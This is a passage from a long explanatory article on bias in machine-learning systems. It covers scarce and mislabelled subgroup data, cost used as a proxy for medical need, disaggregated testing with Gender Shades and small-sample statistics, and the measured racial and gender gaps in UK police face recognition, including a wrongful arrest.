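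However, a developer needs examples of a group to measure its distance from others, and small samples tend to make that distance look too large. The smallest group in the skin data had only 60 pictures. The comparisons also split people into two broad groups, such as white and non-white, so a finding that the split doesn't matter may hide a smaller group for which it does.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

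Developers often can't get more data of the same kind. A hospital that has used all its own records, for example, has to borrow from other hospitals, whose patients and practices differ. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of adding such data, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group.

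At one hospital, adding data from any of the other hospitals improved accuracy overall and for both white and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". This may be because "Other" combines people who have little in common except that they fit none of the named categories, so data on "Other" patients elsewhere may be of little help with those at this hospital.

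Tan and colleagues then tried three sensible ways to choose which data to add: picking the sources with the highest proportion of the target group, those with the most members of that group, or those whose patients most resembled the hospital's. None reliably predicted an improvement. Adding more patients from the same hospital usually helped, but typically less than adding data from the best outside source, which nobody could have identified in advance using these rules.

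A more promising clue was the difference between the proportion of a group that the model flagged and the proportion that had the outcome. If a model flags 20% of a group's patients when only 10% have the outcome, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. The strong correlation that the researchers found between this difference and accuracy is therefore partly arithmetic and less surprising than it looks. Data from a hospital where the outcome is more common could create such a difference by making the model flag too many people. The researchers got the best results by combining new data with *calibration*, which adjusts a model's scores after training so that, for example, about 30% of the patients with a score of 30% have the outcome.

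### Learning from wrong labels

Adding examples of a group can make a model worse if those examples are mislabelled. In the income data of Ceccon and colleagues, mislabelling 20% of the high-earning women widened the gap to 21 points, the same as deleting every woman from the training data. Mislabelling all of the high-earning women widened it to 55 points. This is *label bias*, in which labels are wrong more often for one group than for another. It can arise when doctors miss a disease more often in some groups of patients and those patients are recorded as healthy.

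Whether a model repeats such mistakes depends on how easily it can identify the group, as Jones and Glocker found when they relabelled a quarter of one group's sick patients as healthy. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, first ran that experiment on eleven combinations of data set and patient group, with skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. For each, they trained ten models on the wrong labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all on the original labels. They explain the result by splitting what a model learns into what it learns about each group:

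P(label "sick" | image) = Σ P(label "sick" | image, g) × P(g | image).

Suppose 60% of patients with a certain ambiguous scan result have the disease. Group B makes up 20% of patients, and a quarter of its sick members are wrongly labelled "healthy". If the model can identify members of group B, it learns a probability of 60% × 0.75 = 45% for them, which is below a 50% threshold, so it misses the disease. If it can't, it learns 60% × 0.95 = 57% for everyone and still detects the disease, because correct labels from other patients outweigh the wrong ones.

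This protection fails if the mislabelled group is large. If group B makes up 80% of patients, a model that can't tell the groups apart learns a figure of 48% (60% × 0.8) for everyone. It misses the disease in both groups, and a fairness test that compares them will find no gap.

Jones and colleagues also checked whether their models had stored information about patients' groups. Models trained on wrong labels had stored more of this information when the images made the group easier to identify, but models trained on the original labels did not show this pattern. The wrong labels seem to have led the models to use group membership. A later study of breast scans, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), mislabelled 30% of one group's cases and confirmed that a group's size and the ease of identifying it have separate effects. But its groups differed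 in the scanning equipment, so the result may not apply to groups of people.

In these experiments, the researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had changed them. A company's test data usually contain the same mistakes as its training data, so a model that repeats them gets a good score.

Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of a group's "yes" labels and found that, in six of eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when they left the group out of training than when they included it with those labels. The gap was 13 points smaller for unmarried people, but most of the other differences were well within the variation between runs. The finding therefore supports checking labels but doesn't justify excluding people.

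### Cost in place of illness

A label can also accurately record the wrong thing. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train a model on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. (Ceccon and colleagues instead use the word for features that reveal a person's group.) US health systems used one such model to choose patients for extra care. They wanted to find the people with the greatest medical needs, but the model predicted health-care costs.

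Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they have less access to care. If one patient sees specialists and costs $10,000 a year, while an equally sick patient can't get appointments and costs $6,000, a model that uses cost to measure need will rank the first patient higher, even if it predicts costs perfectly. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

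More records of Black patients would not have corrected the bias, because they would have contained the same low costs. A standard comparison of accuracy by race would not have revealed it either, because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the model predicted costs equally well for both groups. Predicting costs was the wrong task for choosing whom to help, though it might be reasonable for an insurer planning its budget.

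Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. That paper also notes that they studied a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the 2019 figures may not apply elsewhere. Researchers have since tried to catch such problems earlier. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks developers whether the quantity they predict is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* used 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels. That was enough to identify the least biased of the three, which is encouraging because a hospital could make this comparison before training a full model.

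Instruments can also produce wrong labels, as when a pulse oximeter overestimates the oxygen in a dark-skinned patient's blood.

### The friend who goes backwards

Treviranus describes a case in which more data made a model more confident in the same mistake. She told This is HCD that a transport ministry asked her team in 2013 to try out models that would decide whether an automated vehicle at an intersection should proceed, stop or turn. She tested them with footage of a friend who propels herself backwards in her wheelchair, quickly and efficiently. People who meet this friend at an intersection often think she has lost control and try to push her back to the side she came from.

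Every model chose to proceed, which in a real vehicle would have meant running her over. The developers told Treviranus not to worry, because they only needed to add data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. Some added more than a proportional share. When Treviranus tested the models again, they all made the same decision with greater confidence. She thinks the new data had taught them that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

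More data could plausibly strengthen a model's wrong prediction about an unusual person. If all n wheelchair users in its training data moved forwards, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 92% for 10 people and 99.9% for 1,000. The larger sample gives a better estimate for wheelchair users in general, but it also makes the model assign a higher probability to the same wrong prediction about Treviranus's friend.

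As evidence that this happened, the story is weak. It is one person's recollection 13 years later, about systems she doesn't name, and there are no published data to check. Earlier accounts also differ:

- Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend called Adam who propels himself backwards with his feet. She predicts that machines are unlikely to understand him better than strangers do, but doesn't mention a test, although the article is about automated vehicles.
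- Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, mention a wheelchair user who moves this way, again without a test. Treviranus was one of the authors.
- Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, does describe a test, as "anecdotal evidence", but with a single model that failed to recognise the friend as a person.

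There may be innocent reasons for this. Treviranus may have changed details to protect her friend's privacy, and she told the podcast that others have sometimes retold the story inaccurately. But the difference matters because her account and Moura's describe different faults. If a model doesn't recognise a wheelchair user as a person, its training data may have included too few wheelchair users, and the developers' remedy could work. If it recognises her but misjudges her direction, it needs footage of people going backwards, or a way to measure how she is actually moving.

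### Telling the causes apart

Too little data is a likely cause when developers can identify the group, its examples are labeled correctly, and the model's error on the group is still falling as they add more of its data. They can check whether error is still falling by training on a quarter, half and all of the group's examples. If error falls from 20% to 15% to 11%, more data will probably help, but if it only falls from 20% to 19.8% to 19.7%, they should look for another cause. Scarcity appears to have been the problem with IBM's face data.

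This check doesn't reveal wrong labels or bad proxies, because the error can fall steadily while the model gets better at predicting the wrong answer. Finding them takes information from outside the data set. A hospital could ask doctors to re-examine a few hundred patients from each group and compare their diagnoses with the recorded labels. If the labels understate illness in one group, the hospital should correct them or choose a different quantity to predict before it collects more records. Adding records also doesn't help if they all lack a relevant measurement, such as the 89-year-old gymnast's fitness.

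For some people, no realistic dataset would be large enough. If one pedestrian in 100,000 moves backwards in a wheelchair, a random sample would need 10 million pedestrians to include about 100 of them. A developer who has heard of Treviranus's friend can film her instead, and the model may then handle her well, but it will be no better prepared for the next person who moves in a way nobody thought to film. Places can be outliers too, and Deitz (2023) explores this problem in *Outlier bias* using curb ramps.

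Collecting data about unusual people can also harm them. Trewin and colleagues warn that disclosing a disability can be dangerous, and Moura adds that disabled people already face excess surveillance. The rarer someone's combination of traits, the easier it is to identify them from a record that omits their name.

A system can sometimes avoid the problem by depending less on recognition. A car that stops for anything moving into its path doesn't have to recognize wheelchairs or model which way they usually go.

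## How can a test find errors that an average hides?

Testers can report the error rate for each subgroup as well as the overall rate. This is called *disaggregated testing*. The US Food and Drug Administration requires something similar for clinical trials, with separate results by race, gender and age. Disaggregated testing works well for groups that are easy to name and recruit, but badly for small groups and for people who don't fit into any group.

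### Designing the test

A company testing the door that unlocks by face recognition should choose which groups of people to compare before it sees any results, because anyone who compares enough groups afterwards will find a gap in error rates by chance. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) contrasts social categories, such as race, with visible features, such as skin tone or glasses. A gap between races matters because it may add to existing injustice, while a gap between skin tones is a better clue to what goes wrong in the camera. Race is also hard to judge from a photograph, so testers who need to know it should ask people directly.

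The company then needs enough people from each group. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 20 of the 2% for whom the door works badly, so they make up far more than 2% of a good test set. Existing data sets are cheap but may include hardly anyone from a rare group. Recruiting volunteers costs more, but the company can then choose how many people to include from each group, ask for their consent and pay them.

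Other differences between the groups can distort the comparison. If everyone with glasses stood in poor light, nobody could tell whether the glasses or the light caused the failures. NIST found more false rejections for Asian faces than for Black or white ones, but Barocas and colleagues point out that this may reflect differences in the time between the two photographs in each pair. Testing everyone in good light avoids the confusion but hides another problem, because poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin. Testing every group in several kinds of light is safer.

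Before the test, the company should set the threshold to the value the door will use. It should count false matches and false rejections separately, because a false match lets in a stranger and a false rejection keeps out an employee. It should also count people whose faces the camera never detected, since they can't get in either.

Each rate needs a margin of uncertainty. If the door rejects 6 of 200 people, the observed rate is 3%, but a standard 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. Error rates are also easier to interpret than accuracy. When accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and twice as many people are shut out.

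### Gender Shades

Researchers had compared face recognition across races and genders since the early 2000s, but *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the method famous. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the people in two existing test collections, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the study called the first three "lighter" and the other three "darker". It used skin type because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many shades.

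The table gives the percentage of faces that each product mislabelled.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Looking at gender or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of women and 16.5% of darker people, but 34.5% of darker women. The test included about 270 darker women, so these rates have a margin of error of roughly five or six points either way, which is too small for chance to explain the gaps.

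The European portraits tended to be sharper, so photo quality might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else.

Researchers repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test hadn't covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Public criticism may have pushed the three named companies to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's error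 rates a year earlier for comparison. The repeat test used the same portraits, so it doesn't show how well the new versions worked on other photographs.

IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own version of the test, but the rate was 17.0% in the repeat test. IBM counted only answers its system gave with more than 99% confidence. Trewin's statement that IBM cut the disparity by an order of magnitude seems to rest on IBM's figure, which is a tenth of the original 34.7%. The repeat test suggests that IBM only halved the error rate, and that its rebalanced data was less successful than it first appeared.

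### What thirty successes can show

Suppose 30 people from one group try the door and all of them get in. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)³⁰.

A door that fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of working for all 30 people in a test. Even a door that fails 9.5% of the time would produce a perfect result one time in twenty, and testers usually take such a result to rule out only failure rates above that. Dividing 3 by the number of people tested gives approximately the same limit.

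| People tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that a door with a 5% failure rate passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost zero |

The 30 attempts must come from different people, because 30 attempts by one person mainly show how well the door works for that person. The South African check in *Gender Shades* included only about 27 lighter women, so Microsoft's true error rate for them could be about 10% despite its perfect score. That is still well below the 23.8% for darker women, so the conclusion that the system did worse on darker women holds.

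Gaps between groups are also hard to detect in small samples. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated a model that correctly identified 85% of positive cases in a large group and 70% in smaller ones. A statistical test detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the small group had 5 positive cases, and in about 95% when it had 120. Subgroups in real data are often too small. In a comparison of two clinical models, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough patients for a reliable answer.

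Combining features makes this much worse. Five age bands, two sexes and six skin types give 60 groups. If the 1,270 parliamentarians were spread evenly among them, each group would have about 21 people, and a system that made no errors on a group in the test could still have a true failure rate of 13% for that group. Putting 300 people in every group would require 18,000 volunteers.

Testing 60 groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% standard, about three groups will appear to differ from the rest even if the system works equally well for everyone. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), which includes subgroups that software found automatically, requires stronger evidence for each comparison to limit these false alarms. But that makes real problems in small groups even harder to detect.

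Statisticians can get better estimates from small samples by combining information across groups. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) does this when some categories have few labelled cases. Such methods generally pull a small group's estimate towards those of other groups, which helps if the group is typical but makes the estimate misleading if it isn't.

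When a test finds no significant gap for a small group, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling the result unresolved. If testers have reason to suspect harm, they should look at other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how it reaches decisions. For example, a tester doesn't need to recruit 300 people with tremors to work out that a door will fail some of them if it requires users to hold their heads still.

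### Why disability resists group testing

A single "disabled" category can hide errors, just as an overall average can. Trewin and colleagues give the example of an online job test that works for wheelchair users but not for people who can't use a mouse. If 90 wheelchair users complete the test and 10 people who can't use a mouse don't, the success rate for "disabled people" is 90%. Splitting the category into smaller groups helps, but only while each group is large enough to test.

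Testers may not know who is disabled, because people have good reasons not to say. Trewin and colleagues cite a field experiment in which job applicants who disclosed a disability got 26% fewer positive replies from employers, although the disability was unlikely to affect their work. European data-protection law also restricts the use of health data and lets people ask companies to delete their records. As companies store less, they may have no disability information to test a system with.

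In *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Philippa Duell-Piening, who studies disability and human rights, weighs the case for collecting more disability data. Supporters argue that unrepresentative data make systems biased, and that developers need better data to detect and correct the bias. The UN committee that monitors the disability rights convention has also mostly favoured collecting data to fight discrimination.

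Duell-Piening doubts that this will work for very small and varied groups, and also worries about the risks to the people in the data. Researchers have shown that trained models can sometimes leak personal information, and rare details may be especially exposed. A few linked facts, such as someone's migration background, sexual orientation and disability, can be enough to identify them. Companies may also make people disclose such facts to get an essential service. Duell-Piening wants disabled people to keep the right not to disclose, and argues that the evidence of benefit is too weak to justify overriding it.

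This argument is stronger against compulsory data collection for training than against testing with volunteers. A test needs fewer people, and they can agree to take part and have their data deleted afterwards. But volunteers may differ from people who refuse, and recruitment can exclude people by accident. Barocas and colleagues cite a project in which many disabled people couldn't record and upload the video or speech samples that researchers wanted.

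Trewin and colleagues suggest involving "outlier individuals" from the start. The developers of a speech recogniser might work with someone who stutters, and those of a fingerprint system with someone who has no fingers. They write test cases together and decide what the system should do in each. Testing with one person can show that a system fails, and often why, though it can't establish an error rate.

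### Measuring distance from the norm

A test can also score how unusual each case is and compare the unusual cases with the rest. *Centering the Margins* (2023) applied this method to three models that detect abusive comments, using 20,589 comments from news sites. Human readers had labelled the comments for abuse and for mentions of 24 groups, such as Hindus, bisexual people and people with physical disabilities.

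The researchers found outliers with a method called the local outlier factor. Roughly, it calculates

score = average density around a comment's neighbours / density around the comment,

where density is 1 divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. If a comment is 10 units from its neighbours on average, but they are only 2 units from theirs, its score is (1/2) / (1/10) = 5. An ordinary comment scores about 1. The researchers treated the most unusual 5% as outliers. When they measured distance by the groups mentioned, outliers mentioned 3.7 groups on average and other comments 1.5.

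They then compared the models' squared errors. Jigsaw's Perspective tool had 70% higher error on outliers when scoring attacks on people's identity, and 36% higher when scoring general toxicity. On general toxicity, the second model's error was 14% higher on outliers, but the third model's was 2% lower. When the researchers instead defined outliers by unusual wording, the third model's error was 35% higher on outliers. An auditor who uses only one definition of the norm could therefore miss a problem.

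Part of the gap may have little to do with being unusual. The outliers contained more abuse, and a model that gives nearly everything a low score will make larger errors where abuse is common. For Perspective, the outliers' error rose almost in step with the abuse in them:

| Type of abuse | How much more severe among outliers | How much higher Perspective's error was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity attack | 86% | 70% |
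| Severe toxicity | 64% | 59% |
| General toxicity | 40% | 36% |

A fairer comparison would match outliers with ordinary comments that are equally abusive. The study also classified comments by whom they were about, not by who wrote them, so it provides little evidence about errors on unusual users. Its average covers about 1,000 outliers, which may have little in common, so it can hide errors too.

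*Centering the Margins* also acknowledges that labelling communities as outside the norm can harm them, and that developers often use the same technique to delete unusual data. The method seems most useful for choosing cases for people to examine, especially where nobody has recorded the relevant groups.

### From the laboratory to the buyer's door

Good test results may not hold for lower-quality images. The parliamentarians in *Gender Shades* faced the camera in fairly even light, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less controlled photographs. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, used computer-generated faces to test the effect of image quality. They changed the brightness, contrast, pose, blur or resolution of a face, then searched for it among 167 unaltered ones.

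Blur and low resolution made the system miss more genuine matches. But false matches were most common near the original image quality, probably because damage also makes the system rate different people as less similar. Error rates were higher for women and Black people, and highest for Black women. The experiment may understate missed matches in real use, because each damaged image was an edited copy of the one in the database, whereas police usually have to compare photographs taken on different days.

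Accuracy can also fall as the database grows. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes a test with surveillance images in which the correct person came first in 62.0% of searches among 202 people, but in only 48.4% after researchers added 10,000 strangers. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* notes that NIST's mugshot test uses up to 12 million faces, while some systems search hundreds of millions. A few tests come closer to real use, such as the National Physical Laboratory (2023) evaluation of live face recognition for two British police forces.

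A vendor's test may also include a different mix of people than the buyer serves. Suppose the door fails 10% of people over 75 and 1% of everyone else. If 5% of the vendor's test subjects are over 75, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%. In a retirement home where 80% of residents are over 75, it is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. To do this calculation before signing the contract, a buyer needs the failure rate for each age group, not just the average.

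The calculation still fails if the vendor's groups don't fit the buyer's population, or if the vendor's test conditions differ from the buyer's. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition test, uses Brazilian racial categories that people chose for themselves, because American and European categories transfer poorly. It also uses compressed public video instead of clean portraits.

The retirement home could run its own trial at the actual door, with the usual lighting and staff. But if it has only 60 residents and all of them get in, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, so the home also needs the vendor's larger test.

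## Whom does police face recognition wrongly match?

In tests of the software that UK police use to search their national database, wrong matches were far more common for Black and Asian people than for white people, and most common for Black women. Newer software showed no such gap on the same photographs. The number of innocent people affected also depends on how similar two faces must be to count as a match, the size of the database, and what officers do with a match.

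### Searching millions of photographs

A phone that unlocks to its owner's face performs *verification*, comparing one face with one stored record. Police usually need *identification*, a search for one face among many records. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person (the "probe"), such as a frame from a shop's camera. The software scores the probe's similarity to each photograph in the database and returns the highest-scoring photographs as a list of candidates. Police can limit the length of the list and set a minimum score, or threshold, for candidates.

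Every comparison is a chance to make a mistake. Suppose that two different people score above the threshold with probability f, and that the person in the probe isn't in the database. With N photographs, the chance of getting at least one wrong candidate is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

The table applies this to one group whose faces falsely match once in ten million comparisons and another with ten times that rate.

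| Photographs searched | f = 1 in 10 million | f = 1 in 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,800 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 18,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 180,000 | 1.8% | 16% |
| 19 million | 85% | Almost 100% |

The two groups look similar in the last row only because most searches for either group return at least one wrong candidate. On average, a search returns about 2 wrong candidates for someone in the first group and 19 for someone in the second. NIST cautions that this formula suits software that treats a search as N separate comparisons. Some products work differently, so testers have to measure their errors in full searches.

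Wrong matches also depend on whose photographs are in the database. Software mostly confuses people with others of similar age, sex and ancestry, so members of a group with more photographs on file have more potential lookalikes. If one group's members are ten times as likely to be confused with each other as another group's, and have twice as many photographs on file, a search for one of them will return about twenty times as many wrong candidates.

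When police use face recognition to identify a burglar on camera, a wrong match puts at risk the people whose photographs the police already hold, rather than the burglar.

### Which faces the software confuses

NIST published a large study of these differences in 2019, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. A second report in 2022 discussed how to summarise them, and NIST now keeps a public table, last updated in March 2025. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold at which 0.003% of pairs falsely match overall. It then measures the false match rate in 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Both people in each pair come from the same group, and the photographs are high-quality portraits.

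As of March 2025, the top-performing face recognition system falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, as quoted in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software.

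That ratio compares two extreme groups, and 358 times a tiny rate may still be tiny. A rate that low may hardly matter for unlocking a phone, but it can produce wrong candidates in a search of 19 million photographs. NIST's table also includes less extreme measures, such as the worst group's rate divided by the average, and the rate for people born in East Africa divided by the rate for people born in Eastern Europe, averaged over age and sex.

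NIST considers anatomical similarity between faces the primary cause of false matches, and also points to underrepresentation in the training data. But anatomy can't set a fixed limit on accuracy, since software has improved on the same groups. Software from the German company Cognitec had its highest false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over. That rate fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a version submitted in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

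Some developers had done better even earlier. Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report* quotes NIST's 2019 finding that differences in false positives were "undetectable" for some identification algorithms. An industry association complained that critics paid too much attention to the worst products. The complaint was fair, but a buyer still has to choose one of the better products and keep it up to date.

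Missed matches have different causes from wrong matches. NIST found that they depend strongly on the photograph. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Better cameras and lighting can reduce these errors.

### The UK's national database

UK police run around 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the images police search with usually come from security cameras, phones, doorbells, dashboard cameras or social media. Police call these searches *retrospective* because they take place after an incident. The searches use Cognitec software, last upgraded in 2021.

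The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested police face recognition with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. Researchers placed these among about 180,000 custody photographs, which were split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. ("Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.) They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

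With no minimum match score, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. When the minimum was set at 0.9, it returned no wrong candidates but found only 91.9% of the people it should have. The share it found was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

The largest differences appeared at a more lenient threshold of 0.8. The table shows how often a search returned someone when the right person wasn't in the database.

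| Person in the probe | Searches with a wrong candidate |
| --- | --- |
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

As in *Gender Shades*, breaking down the results by both race and sex shows more than using either alone. Black women were wrongly matched 25 times as often as Black men, who were still wrongly matched ten times as often as white people overall.

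These ratios are much less precise than they look. About 1,640 of the searches were of white volunteers, so 0.04% is roughly one wrong result, and a second would have doubled the rate. The 60 Black women had about ten photographs each, so their 9.9% is about 58 searches. Those could all come from six women who each resembled somebody in the database in every picture. The laboratory found the differences statistically significant, and Black women almost certainly fared worse, but "100 times worse" is only a rough estimate.

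Police may use a threshold other than 0.8. The Home Office hasn't disclosed which threshold they use, but it says that with it the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches, if that person is in the database. The laboratory measured 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9, so the police threshold must be below 0.9, but it could be above or below 0.8. The Home Office acknowledges that, at the threshold police use, the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances".

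The national database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so the test's percentages can't be read as error rates for the national database. If the formula above applied, and both databases had the same mix of people and quality of photographs, then at a threshold of 0.8 the chance of a wrong candidate would rise from 0.04% to about 4% for white people and from 5.5% to over 99% for Black people. The second figure is probably too high because errors cluster on certain faces and the databases have different mixes of people.

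### The threshold police raised and then lowered

In autumn 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but it reversed the decision the following month. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from the council's documents that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now returning "results of limited benefit".

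Whether the higher threshold was a mistake depends on how many of the 10,500 lost results were correct. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of the genuine matches. If real searches had behaved that way, most of the lost results must have been wrong, and police lost little of use. But the test used sharp photographs. A blurred face from a shop's camera gets a lower score even when the match is genuine, so the higher threshold may also have removed many useful leads. Police could find out by checking how many of the earlier candidates led to a confirmed identification. Wilding and Boffey report no such count, so the forces' complaint shows only that they had fewer leads.

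The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. CaraComp, citing the police inspectorate's findings, reports that UK forces made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The methods of counting matches may differ slightly, but 74% is so far above the 14% under the strict setting that police seem unlikely to have returned to it.

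### Better software on the same faces

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and custody photographs. The right person came first in all 3,513 searches. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the software made every correct match and no false ones, so there was no difference between groups.

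The laboratory also tried thresholds outside that range. At a very strict threshold, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. At a lenient threshold, where 5% of searches returned a wrong candidate, the laboratory reported significant differences only by age, with rates of 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. The racial gap in false matches was no longer significant there, even though the overall error rate was higher than Cognitec's at 0.8. Both tests used the same faces, so most of the older system's racial gap must come from its software, not the faces.

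Software with a perfect test score can still make mistakes in use. The test found no errors among 60 Black women, but dividing 3 by the number of people tested shows that a problem could still affect up to 5% of Black women. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while a face on a street camera may be small, blurred and half hidden. A database of 19 million also contains many more lookalikes, so the range of thresholds that produce no errors may be narrower there or may not exist. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the system will be monitored in use and allows for changes to its settings.

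The replacement does not appear to have ended the problem yet. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to start operational tests early in 2026, and a few months later it said the new national system was still under development. In November 2026 inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### From a candidate to an arrest

A false match does little harm if officers recognise it as false. Under the Home Office's procedure, a trained operator looks at the candidates, and an investigating officer then reviews any match and looks for other evidence. Police must treat the result as intelligence, a lead they still have to check. The National Physical Laboratory's tests deliberately left out this human review, so they don't show how many errors it catches.

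In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. They held him for almost 10 hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that face recognition software had matched him with a suspect on camera footage. Choudhury, who has a beard, described the suspect as clean-shaven, lighter-skinned and about ten years younger. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. By his account, the officers who came to interview him said they knew from the pictures that he wasn't the suspect.

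Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force said that officers had made their own visual comparison after the software's match. This human check is supposed to prevent mistaken arrests, but the officers repeated the software's mistake. The force also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Bias is a plausible cause given the test results for Asian faces, but a single arrest can't establish it, because a search of 19 million photographs will sometimes find a lookalike for anyone.

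Even careful reviewers are poor protection against this type of error, because the software has already searched millions of faces for the ones most like the probe, so even its wrong matches tend to look right. An officer who checks where the candidate was that day adds more than a second officer who compares the same two pictures.

Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept the picture, and they have now taken another. Guidance cited by the National Physical Laboratory suggests storing several pictures of a person to improve the chance of a match, but extra pictures can also give the software more chances to match the wrong person.

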